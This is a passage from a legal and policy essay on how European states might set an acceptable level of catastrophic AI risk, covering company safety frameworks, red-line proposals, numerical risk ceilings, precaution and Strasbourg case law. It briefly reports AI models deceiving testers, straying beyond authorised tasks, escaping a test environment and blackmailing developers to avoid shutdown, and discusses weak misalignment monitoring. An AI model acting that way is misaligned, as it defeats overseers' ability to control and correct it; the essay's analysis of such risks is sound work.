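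The reasoning makes sense for each model on its own, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than those freely available. But it allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone else, and the total risk can rise while each company truthfully reports a small increase. Relative standards are not always lax. European transport regulation requires new systems to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, but existing trains provide a baseline with a long safety record, and frontier AI has no comparable record.

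### What twelve company frameworks tolerate

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

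Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI 13%, and almost all the others below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented a process for choosing it. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory.

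OpenAI and xAI set thresholds for the severity of harm, but these do not cover its probability. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI uses a lower threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept. Its framework does not make clear whether the company would release a model with a 1% chance of killing thousands of people or would require the chance to be no higher than 0.001%.

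There are reasons for some caution about the scores. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the evaluation, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. The evaluation covers only what companies have written down, so a company with a vague document could still be careful in practice. It is also somewhat dated, since Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026. But the main finding on risk tolerance depends little on the scoring method, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

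### Two decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

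OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own rules, with no known order from a regulator. It had also chosen the standard, run the tests and decided that the results were not good enough. A government could present this as delegation working well, but with a lower standard OpenAI could have released the same model, and critics would have had no agreed level of risk to cite against it. A competitor with identical test results might have released its model.

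The other decision was Anthropic's judgment that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this judgment in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

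METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that were not in the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that relies on a model's limited capabilities becomes less reliable as models improve. The Code of Practice partly anticipates this by requiring companies to state when their justification would no longer hold. The lack of a risk limit expressed as a probability is a harder problem. METR could assess only whether the evidence supported the word "low", and without such a limit no review could have established whether a low risk was low enough. Still, METR's detailed criticism casts some doubt on the idea that only the developer can judge its models.

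### Is the level of risk a goal or a means?

A state that leaves the level of risk to companies would have a wide margin of appreciation if a court treated that decision as a choice of means, but a narrow one if the court treated it as a failure to set a goal, provided that the Court extended the climate rule to AI. No court is known to have decided how to classify such a decision or whether the climate rule applies to AI.

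The argument for delegation is that a general public goal already exists, and company frameworks are one technique for reaching it. Developers have to reduce systemic risks, and those that have signed the Code may proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Like the Court's most general requirement in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, to prevent serious and irreversible harm, this goal contains no number. On this view, a regulator with powers to inspect and fine checks whether the frameworks achieve the goal.

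Methods for measuring these risks are also immature. Ziosi and colleagues point out that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control, and that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. If the law required a probability below one in a million, companies could choose assumptions that put their estimates below that threshold, and the regulator would struggle to prove them wrong. A government could reasonably prefer to require tests that are feasible to run.

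AI also changes so quickly that a limit written by officials could be out of date before it applied. Under the Code, a company must reassess its framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, whereas the experts who chaired the drafting suggested reviewing the Code itself about every two years. In July 2025 they warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

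British nuclear regulation is a partial precedent. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe how operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the plant is safe. Numerical thresholds matter less than in the United States, and the regulator judges each plant individually. In *Athanassoglou*, the Court left the regulation of nuclear power to national democratic processes.

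The precedent also supports the other side, because the British regulator decides whether the operator has done enough. Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its harms, and companies must prove that they meet it. Their description of AI regulation as mostly voluntary is out of date in Europe, but they are still right that AI differs from these industries in who defines acceptable risk.

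A developer earns the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has a reason to tolerate more risk than the public would. Companies can also weaken their own standards. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft thresholds in cyber tests. Almost all companies also scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input about their risk tolerance, although the Court expects states to let the public take part in environmental decisions that put them at risk.

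In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment at a private school, the Strasbourg Court held that a state cannot absolve itself of responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. The boy lost on other grounds, and running a school is very different from regulating an industry. But the general principle would make it difficult for a government to answer a complaint about the level of AI risk simply by referring to a company's framework.

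*KlimaSeniorinnen* is closer on the facts. The Court required the state itself to define and quantify its path, and rejected the excuse that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget. A government that left every figure to developers would not have set its own path and would have no reason for accepting theirs.

The arguments seem to favour delegating measurement and safeguards to companies, but not the choice of how much risk is acceptable. Estimating how much a model helps someone make a pathogen requires laboratory expertise. Deciding what chance of mass death the public should bear is a political judgment that companies have no special competence to make. The difficulty of measuring risk is still a good reason not to rely on a numerical ceiling alone.

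A state could reduce its legal exposure without first setting its own level of acceptable risk, by requiring each developer to state the probability and severity of harm it would accept, including the uncertainty, and letting a regulator reject that level. This would resemble the Court's demand that Switzerland quantify its emissions by some method, though extending that demand to AI is an inference. A state that neither set a level nor reviewed the one a company had chosen would be in a much weaker position.

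EU member states would have a further defence. Because the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, a government could argue that it can no longer set the level of acceptable risk. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the Court presumed that a state complies with the Convention when it merely carries out binding EU obligations, unless the protection of rights in the particular case is manifestly deficient. An applicant would have to argue that protection is manifestly deficient if the developer decides how much risk of mass death to tolerate. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is outside the EU and could not rely on this defence.

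## Red lines, numerical ceilings and precaution: candidates for an AI protective goal

If companies should not decide alone how much risk of mass death the public bears, states need their own protective goal. They have not agreed on one, but there are four candidates. States could prohibit certain capabilities and behaviours. They could cap the yearly probability of a catastrophe, much as nuclear regulators cap the risk of death from a reactor. They could adopt a general formula against serious and irreversible harm, like the one in paragraph 546 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Or each state could set its own level of acceptable risk, publish it and defend it.

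The 1.5°C limit was useful in court because scientists could measure warming, governments had accepted the limit, and judges could compare a state's plans with it. Each of the four candidates for an AI protective goal lacks at least one of these features.

### Three proposals for red lines

The World Economic Forum (2025) explains that red lines can apply to harmful uses of AI by people or to harmful behaviour by AI systems themselves. European law already bans some uses, such as social scoring. But according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), none of the prohibitions in the EU AI Act limits what a system may be capable of.

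The most specific list of forbidden capabilities and behaviours comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together leading scientists to discuss extreme risks. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists issued after meeting in Beijing, no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people have expressly approved this and are helping;
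- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

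The scientists wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems would not cross these lines. They presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This was not a commitment, and no government is known to have adopted the list.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, but no state is among the listed signatories. The campaign endorses no particular line but gives examples, such as bans on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. With less than four weeks until the deadline, no such agreement is known.

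On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, similarly called on the countries that host AI development, or belong to its supply chains, to agree on what AI should never be allowed to do. As an example of AI that is "too powerful", he described a system that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. The Next Web reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Türk cannot bind states, and no government is known to have adopted his proposal.

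### Testing and reviewing a red line

Judges are used to deciding whether someone has broken a prohibition. A court could check, without estimating the probability of extinction, whether a state had banned a capability, whether anyone supervised the ban, and what the authorities did after a breach.

A regulator would still have to find out whether a model can cross the line. Words like "unduly" and "substantially" leave room for dispute, and the tests are unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly alter the result, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous scenario. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's statement that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. The line on deception is the hardest to test, because a model able to mislead its testers consistently might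 pass.

A red line does not entirely avoid the problem of acceptable risk. If no test can rule out a forbidden capability, a state has to decide how confident it must be that a model lacks the capability before it lets a company release the model. The same prohibition would be much stricter if the state required 99.999% confidence rather than 99%.

Red lines would also have to qualify as goals rather than means. In the Austrian climate case, the Court held that applicants have no right to a particular measure of their choosing. A ban on self-copying models would look like such a measure if no state had accepted the ban. If European states had agreed on it, it would look more like the internationally anchored targets that the Court relied on in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

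Even specialists have not agreed on a single list of red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) sets out seven areas for them, including loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and children's safety. The specific lines participants discussed had notable support but not full consensus.

### What governments have signed

In autumn 2026 several governments agreed on texts about frontier AI, but none of the texts contains a red line on capabilities or an acceptable-risk level. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Twelve of the original 20 are members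 of the Council of Europe, including Germany, Spain and Türkiye.

The signatories declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They called for mandatory testing before release, and for states to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the thresholds, or any consequence of crossing one other than convening states.

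On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a further text in Paris. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes commitments to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers also promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. France and the United Kingdom signed in Paris but were not on the September list, so at least 14 of the Council of Europe's 46 members have now endorsed at least one of the two texts.

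Agreement beyond Europe is weaker. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A few days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

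An applicant in Strasbourg could use these texts to show growing agreement that frontier AI is dangerous and needs supervision, but not agreement on how safe it has to be.

### A ceiling borrowed from aviation or nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites limits from aviation and nuclear power that a regulator might borrow. The American aviation limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Under the British nuclear limits, a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

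The nuclear figures limit the risk to one person. If 10,000 people live near a reactor and each faces a yearly 1 in 10,000 risk of death, one of them would die each year on average. If an AI system has a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, each person faces the same risk, but the expected number of deaths is 800,000 a year. A limit on individual risk therefore cannot simply be applied to human extinction.

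The lower nuclear figure does not solve the problem either:

| Yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths per year | Approximate chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 1 in 10 million |

These calculations assume that the yearly risk stays constant. They also leave out the fact that extinction, unlike many separate accidents, would mean no survivors to rebuild and no later generations.

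The aviation limit raises a different problem. It is set per flight-hour, and AI has no equivalent unit, so one would have to be chosen, and that choice would matter more than the choice of number. If the limit applied to each hour that one model is in operation, the yearly chance of catastrophe could be as high as about 1 in 114,000, which amounts to some 70,000 expected deaths. If it applied to each hour that each copy runs, a million copies could together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every hour.

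A regulator could set several limits, permitting a lower probability for larger disasters. According to Koessler and colleagues, thresholds that combine several pairs of likelihood and severity seem to be much more common than those with a single pair. Several limits would suit AI better than a single one, but someone would still have to decide how much less likely a billion deaths must be than a thousand.

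### How far estimates of the risk diverge

A ceiling is useful only if a regulator can estimate whether a developer is below it. Expert opinion gives little help. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites two surveys of AI researchers from 2022. In one, over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The article also reports estimates of 10% or more for human extinction. By contrast, the Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, dismissed such scenarios as having "no basis in reality".

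A 10% chance of extinction over a century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 950 a year, roughly ten times the level that British regulators call unacceptable for a nuclear plant. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would put the risk below every limit in the table. These two camps could differ by a factof thousands in their estimates of the same model's risk, and so disagree about whether it complied.

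The surveys predate every model now in use, so they are poor evidence of what experts think in December 2026. Newer estimates might be better informed, but they would still be judgments about an event with no precedent, so a court could not check them against past accidents. Expert opinion can show that a danger deserves investigation, but it is much weaker evidence that the yearly risk is 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 5,000.

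Some proposals replace the probability with the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed international thresholds for regulating models that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a 10,000-fold difference. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, Sundeep Waslekar of the Strategic Foresight Group proposed in July 2026 that countries agree to treat models as high-risk above a higher threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. But computation is only a rough guide to capability, and algorithms keep improving, so a fixed limit would permit more dangerous models over time.

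For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues do not recommend using a risk ceiling as a strict rule. They suggest that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map how a model could cause harm, and use this analysis to choose the capability thresholds it mainly relies on.

No state is known to have adopted a numerical ceiling for catastrophic AI risk. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they intended to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, but they have not agreed on a common figure. A court could easily compare an official risk estimate with an official limit, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether the estimate was sound, and even worse placed to set the limit itself.

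### A general duty to prevent serious and irreversible harm

An AI version of paragraph 546 might require states to keep the risk from frontier AI below levels capable of causing serious and irreversible harm to human rights.

The climate wording does not fit AI exactly. Higher concentrations of greenhouse gas cause more warming and more damage, so it makes sense to speak of a level to stay below, but a probability doesn't cause harm in that way. Read literally, the AI version could prohibit any model with the slightest chance of causing a catastrophe, but a looser reading would permit any model that a government considered unlikely to cause one.

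The duty would be better attached to things regulators can examine. For example, it could require states to prevent the release of any model that could foreseeably cause serious and irreversible harm on a large scale, even with its safeguards. This version is clearer, but how much risk is too much now depends on how "foreseeably" is interpreted.

The general formula is the candidate governments are most likely to adopt, because many have already accepted most of its content. The Bletchley Declaration recognised the potential for catastrophic harm, and the signatories of the September call agreed that frontier AI poses serious risks. The signatories' demand for human control is narrower than the general formula. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen is in full control of it, so a goal framed only as human control would miss much of the danger from misuse.

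A court could adopt the formula without a number, as the Strasbourg Court did for climate change. But that Court assessed Switzerland by examining the country's own targets and carbon accounting, not by applying the formula alone. In an AI case, the formula would probably put only a state with no serious rules in breach. The older cases on waste and mining already establish roughly that much.

### A duty on each state to set its own level

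The remaining candidate follows the part of *KlimaSeniorinnen* that the Court applied. Each state would decide how much catastrophic AI risk to tolerate, publish its decision with reasons, and update it as the evidence changes. It could express the level as a probability or as a set of capability thresholds with required safeguards, provided it explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to define acceptable risk. They say a regulator would have to decide which scenarios the risk level covers, how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of safety measures, and what to do about uncertainty. A court could require a government to answer these questions publicly without answering them itself.

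Compliance is easier to check here than under a common ceiling, at least at the first stage, because anyone can see whether a state has published a risk level and whether its reasons address the main dangers. It would still be uncertain whether the real risk is below that level, but the state would have to explain how it assessed the risk and could not simply repeat a company's assurance.

The Paris Declaration offers some support. Its signatories committed to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* similarly proposes that developers demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. Neither text obliges a state to publish the level of risk it accepts, and the word "recognized" in the Declaration would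 let a government adopt a standard that a company had written.

The main weakness is that a state could choose to accept a very high level of risk. A government hoping to attract developers might announce that it tolerates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, although most of the people who would die live elsewhere and had no say. In the climate case, judges could compare Switzerland's target with international aims. With AI, they could ask whether the government had considered the evidence and why it was stricter about nuclear reactors, but they would have no agreed figure for deciding whether the level was too high.

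This candidate still suits a court best. It leaves the political choice with elected authorities, and it resembles the duty to quantify emissions that the Court has already imposed. It would also force governments to disclose a choice they now make silently by leaving it to developers. A government that had to publicly defend accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death might well choose a different number.

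### The argument from precaution and the right to life

All four candidates assume that states have to act before experts agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already requires this. Their argument has these steps:

1. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, but the harm would be irreversible and waiting for proof could make action impossible.
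2. The precautionary principle covers such cases. It began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have extended it to areas such as public health and biotechnology.
3. The principle imposes a duty and does not merely permit states to regulate. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must exercise due diligence even where the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
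4. Human rights bodies have built precaution into the right to life, so a state that fails to regulate AI may violate that right.

The last step matters most for Strasbourg because it provides a court where someone could bring a complaint. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so Druzin and colleagues rely on the state's positive obligation to protect life.

In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights applied the obligation to a natural disaster, so the danger does not have to come from a person. By analogy, a state could not avoid responsibility by arguing that an AI system had acted by itself. The article also cites a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court held that states can be responsible for significant damage abroad caused by activities on their territory. That opinion does not bind the European Court, whose own convention protects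 people within a state's jurisdiction.

The hardest obstacle is the requirement of a "real and immediate" risk, which the Strasbourg Court set in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about protecting particular people from violence. Druzin and colleagues consider this too restrictive for threats to society as a whole. They prefer the approach of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee's General Comment No. 36 requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies.

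The article adds that the Strasbourg Court has protected people from dangers that had not yet caused harm, in cases on dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. It uses these cases to define the state's duty, which is to keep assessing the risk and to have the kind of licensing and safety laws that the Court required after the Ümraniye explosion. The state has a margin of appreciation in choosing the means, and the article deliberately leaves open what form AI regulation should take.

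### Objections to the precautionary argument

The legal status of precaution outside environmental law is doubtful, as the article's own footnotes show. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered that the precautionary principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, it applied only to the environment.

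The human rights authorities have the same limitation. The UN Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in General Comment No. 36 in the context of environmental degradation and climate change, and the Inter-American Court was also addressing environmental damage. Extending these statements to software is a reasonable proposal but not yet established law. The extension is easier to defend for an AI-assisted pandemic than for loss of control, because EU courts already apply precaution to public health.

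The article also relies on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. However, the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could use the same reasoning about AI systems that do not yet exist.

Another objection is that precaution would justify restricting too many technologies. Druzin and colleagues point out that experts generally agree the risk from AI is not zero, but the same is true of many technologies that nobody expects states to restrict. The duty therefore needs a threshold of plausibility. "Plausible indications" is a better standard than mere possibility, and test results or incidents could meet it for particular dangers. It would be harder to meet for a superintelligent system that no one has built.

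Critics also argue that precaution ignores the downsides of regulation. The law professor John McGinnis argues that AI progress has sure benefits, while there is no consensus that an existential risk exists. He would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle as paralysing, because both regulation and inaction carry risks.

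The reply is fairly convincing but incomplete. Druzin and colleagues note that Sunstein accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, and favours a large margin of safety in those cases. McGinnis's advice to wait also depends on there being time to act once the danger is clearer, and the possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to doubt this. But Sunstein would still have regulators choose the least costly way of achieving their aim, and he does not tell them what the aim should be.

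### Whether precaution produces a level of protection

One version of the precautionary principle would set a level of protection by requiring developers to prove that their products are safe. A state could then refuse to authorise any model until its developer had done so. Druzin and colleagues take a similar position, arguing that states should not authorise AI products until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood".

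That standard, applied strictly, would probably keep every frontier model off the market, since no developer fully understands what its models might do. The article concedes that this reading lacks sufficient international support. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

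The more widely accepted version of the precautionary principle gives a reason to act without indicating how far to go. In *Tătar*, the Court relied on precaution to support a duty to assess the danger from cyanide and inform the residents, but it set no limit on the danger itself. The Dutch Supreme Court also relied on precaution in *Urgenda* and enforced a numerical emissions target, but the number came from the IPCC's research and from the governments that had recognised it.

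There is no such number to adopt for AI. Precaution is most persuasive when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but without that estimate nobody can justify a particular ceiling. The article by Druzin and colleagues therefore supports a duty to investigate, license and supervise frontier AI much better than it supports any numerical limit.

Precaution could still affect the level a state sets for itself. Suppose credible estimates of a model's yearly risk ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. A government that relied only on the lowest estimate would be treating uncertainty as a reason for less protection, and a court could require it to explain why.

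## Night flights, IVF and DNA databases: whether contested benefits widen discretion

A government that had to justify a lenient limit on catastrophic AI risk would probably point to AI's benefits, such as safer roads, new medicines and economic growth. It could argue that elected politicians should decide how to weigh these against a danger that experts dispute. The European Court of Human Rights is not known to have ruled on this argument for AI, but it has heard similar arguments from the United Kingdom in three Grand Chamber cases, about night flights, fertility treatment and a police DNA database. The United Kingdom won on the main question in the first two cases and lost the third.

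### Night flights at Heathrow

In 1993 the British government changed the rules on night flights at Heathrow. The new scheme gave airlines a quota based on how noisy each aircraft was, so they could run a few loud planes or a larger number of quieter ones. Eight people who lived under or near the flight paths complained that aircraft were ruining their sleep. Ruth Hatton said planes woke her at about 4 a.m. if she did not wear earplugs. Her doctor prescribed antidepressants, and in 1997 she moved house to get away from the noise.

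In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a Chamber found a violation of Article 8 in 2001, partly because the government had never quantified the economic interest it relied on. The Grand Chamber disagreed in 2003 by twelve votes to five. It still had no figure for the cost of ending particular night flights, but thought it "reasonable to assume" that they contributed something to the economy. Airlines had told the government that a typical daily night flight earned £70 million to £175 million a year in revenue and up to £15 million in profit. The five dissenting judges objected that the government's economic claims rested on aviation industry reports, and that a general appeal to the economy was not enough.

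The majority's standard of proof was generous, and a government defending its AI policy would want the same treatment. But the harm in *Hatton* was fairly modest. The Court regarded disturbed sleep as less intimate than the sexual life at stake in *Dudgeon*. It relied on a study in which 2 to 3% of people near airports were especially sensitive to noise, and it observed that these people could move without losing money. The government had also studied the problem for years. It had restricted night flights since 1962, set new rules for no more than five years at a time, and published its research and consulted residents before adopting the scheme.

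For a government regulating AI, the most useful point in *Hatton* is that the wide margin covered both the goal and the means. The scheme was meant to keep noise at "an acceptable level" for local people, and the Court in effect deferred to the government on that level as well as on the quota system. The Court also refused to give environmental rights a special status, whereas in *KlimaSeniorinnen* it held that climate protection should carry considerable weight against competing considerations. *Hatton* is therefore a weaker precedent for grave dangers than for noise.

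The government had also argued that stricter rules would put British airlines at a disadvantage, because other large European airports allowed more night flights. The residents replied that Zürich, Munich and Tokyo banned passenger flights for seven or eight hours a night. The Court accepted that competitiveness was a legitimate concern, but noted that airlines could not operate at will and that the government had resisted their requests for weaker limits. Governments make much the same argument about AI developers, who might move to a country with looser rules, but a state that put no limits on those developers could not point to similar restrictions.

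The Court did find, by sixteen votes to one, that the United Kingdom had violated Article 13, the right to a remedy, because British judges at the time could consider only whether the policy was unlawful or irrational, not whether the disturbance to people's private lives was justified. So even when a state has a wide margin over policy, a national court must be able to examine the balance it strikes, at least when the applicant has an arguable claim.

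### Frozen embryos and fast-moving science

In October 2001 doctors told Natallie Evans that she had pre-cancerous tumours and would lose both ovaries. Before the operation, a clinic created six embryos from her eggs and her partner's sperm by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and froze them. The couple separated the following May. Her former partner, called J. in the judgment, asked the clinic to destroy the embryos, which were her last chance of having a genetically related child. British law, without exception, let either partner withdraw consent at any time before implantation.

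In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 8, by thirteen votes to four. It gave the United Kingdom a wide margin because IVF raised sensitive moral questions "against a background of fast-moving medical and scientific developments", and because European states had no clear common ground. The Court added that the margin is usually wide when a state must balance competing Convention rights. Here Evans's wish to become a parent conflicted with J.'s wish not to, and any solution would completely defeat one of those wishes.

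A government could quote two further passages from *Evans* in an AI case. In one, the Court held that the margin covered both the decision whether to legislate on IVF and the detailed rules. In the other, it repeated that the margin is wider if states disagree about either the importance of an interest or the best means of protecting it, so disagreement about means alone is enough to widen the margin as a whole. European states largely agree that an AI catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about how to prevent one, so under *Evans* they might have a wide margin over both goals and means. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court responded to the same pattern of agreement by reducing the margin over goals and allowing a wide one over means.

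*Evans* does not establish that a state may leave frontier AI unregulated. The United Kingdom had legislated, so the Court did not need to decide what would happen to a state that had not. The case also involved no risk to anyone's life. The Court unanimously found no violation of Article 2, and British law gave embryos no independent rights. The older cases on waste and industrial hazards require a state to have rules for activities that endanger life.

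The Court also relied less on the pace of the science than on the moral disagreement. People differ deeply over whether a man should be able to stop his former partner using their embryos, but hardly anyone thinks mass death is acceptable in itself. The dispute about AI is mostly over how likely a catastrophe is and how much to give up to avoid it. Some of that dispute is about values, which favours the government, but much of it is about facts that a state could investigate.

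A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock investigated IVF from 1982 to 1984, and the UK government consulted the public before Parliament passed the law in 1990. The Court treated this "exceptionally detailed examination" as relevant to its decision. But four judges dissented and warned against a "simplistic, mechanical" approach in which a lack of European consensus leads to a wide margin, and the wide margin to a finding of no violation.

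The Court accepted in *Evans* that a rule without exceptions can promote legal certainty and avoid arbitrary decisions in individual cases. A government that banned a dangerous AI capability outright could use this reasoning to answer a developer's complaint that the ban was inflexible.

### DNA profiles and the "pioneer role"

Police in England took fingerprints and DNA from S., a boy they suspected of attempted robbery, and from Michael Marper, whose partner had accused him of harassment. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. The law allowed the police to keep both people's fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles indefinitely.

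The government had much better evidence of benefits than it had offered in *Hatton*. By September 2005 the national database held 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under pre-2001 law. Investigators had linked 8,251 of them to crime-scene material from 13,079 offences, including 109 murders and 116 rapes.

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights called the government's evidence for keeping DNA records impressive, but noted that the figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many convictions had depended on keeping the records of unconvicted people. In most of the government's examples, the police had matched a suspect's DNA with material from an earlier crime, which they could have done without keeping every suspect's profile indefinitely. The judges accepted that the larger database had helped to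 fight crime, but they unanimously found a violation of Article 8 because the power to keep the data was "blanket and indiscriminate".

The Court also considered only whether the police could keep the data of people who had been suspected but not convicted, not whether DNA databases were justified in general. The government therefore could not defend the contested rule by citing the benefits of the technology as a whole.

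The United Kingdom argued that it was ahead of other states in using DNA against crime, so comparisons with less advanced countries were of limited value. The Court rejected this argument because most other European states with DNA databases required the police to delete the profiles of people who had been acquitted, and this strong consensus narrowed the United Kingdom's margin of appreciation. The Court added that a state "claiming a pioneer role" in developing new technologies has a "special responsibility for striking the right balance".

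### Evidence of AI's benefits

Road safety provides some of the clearest evidence that AI can save lives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published analyses showing that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company has an interest in the result, but a large difference would be hard to dismiss.

In medicine the benefits are further away. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has tested it on patients in a Phase 2 trial. Such trials are fairly small, and a drug normally has to succeed in larger ones before regulators approve it.

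The Council of Europe's handbook adds that AI could advance human rights through faster court proceedings, better diagnosis and teaching suited to each pupil. This helps a government that wants to argue that there are rights on both sides of the balance, but the handbook describes these benefits as possibilities rather than measured results.

A government could therefore show that AI brings some real benefits, but it would struggle to estimate their total size. It might also cite benefits to national security, which the Court addresses in a separate line of cases.

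### The argument that benefits widen the margin over goals

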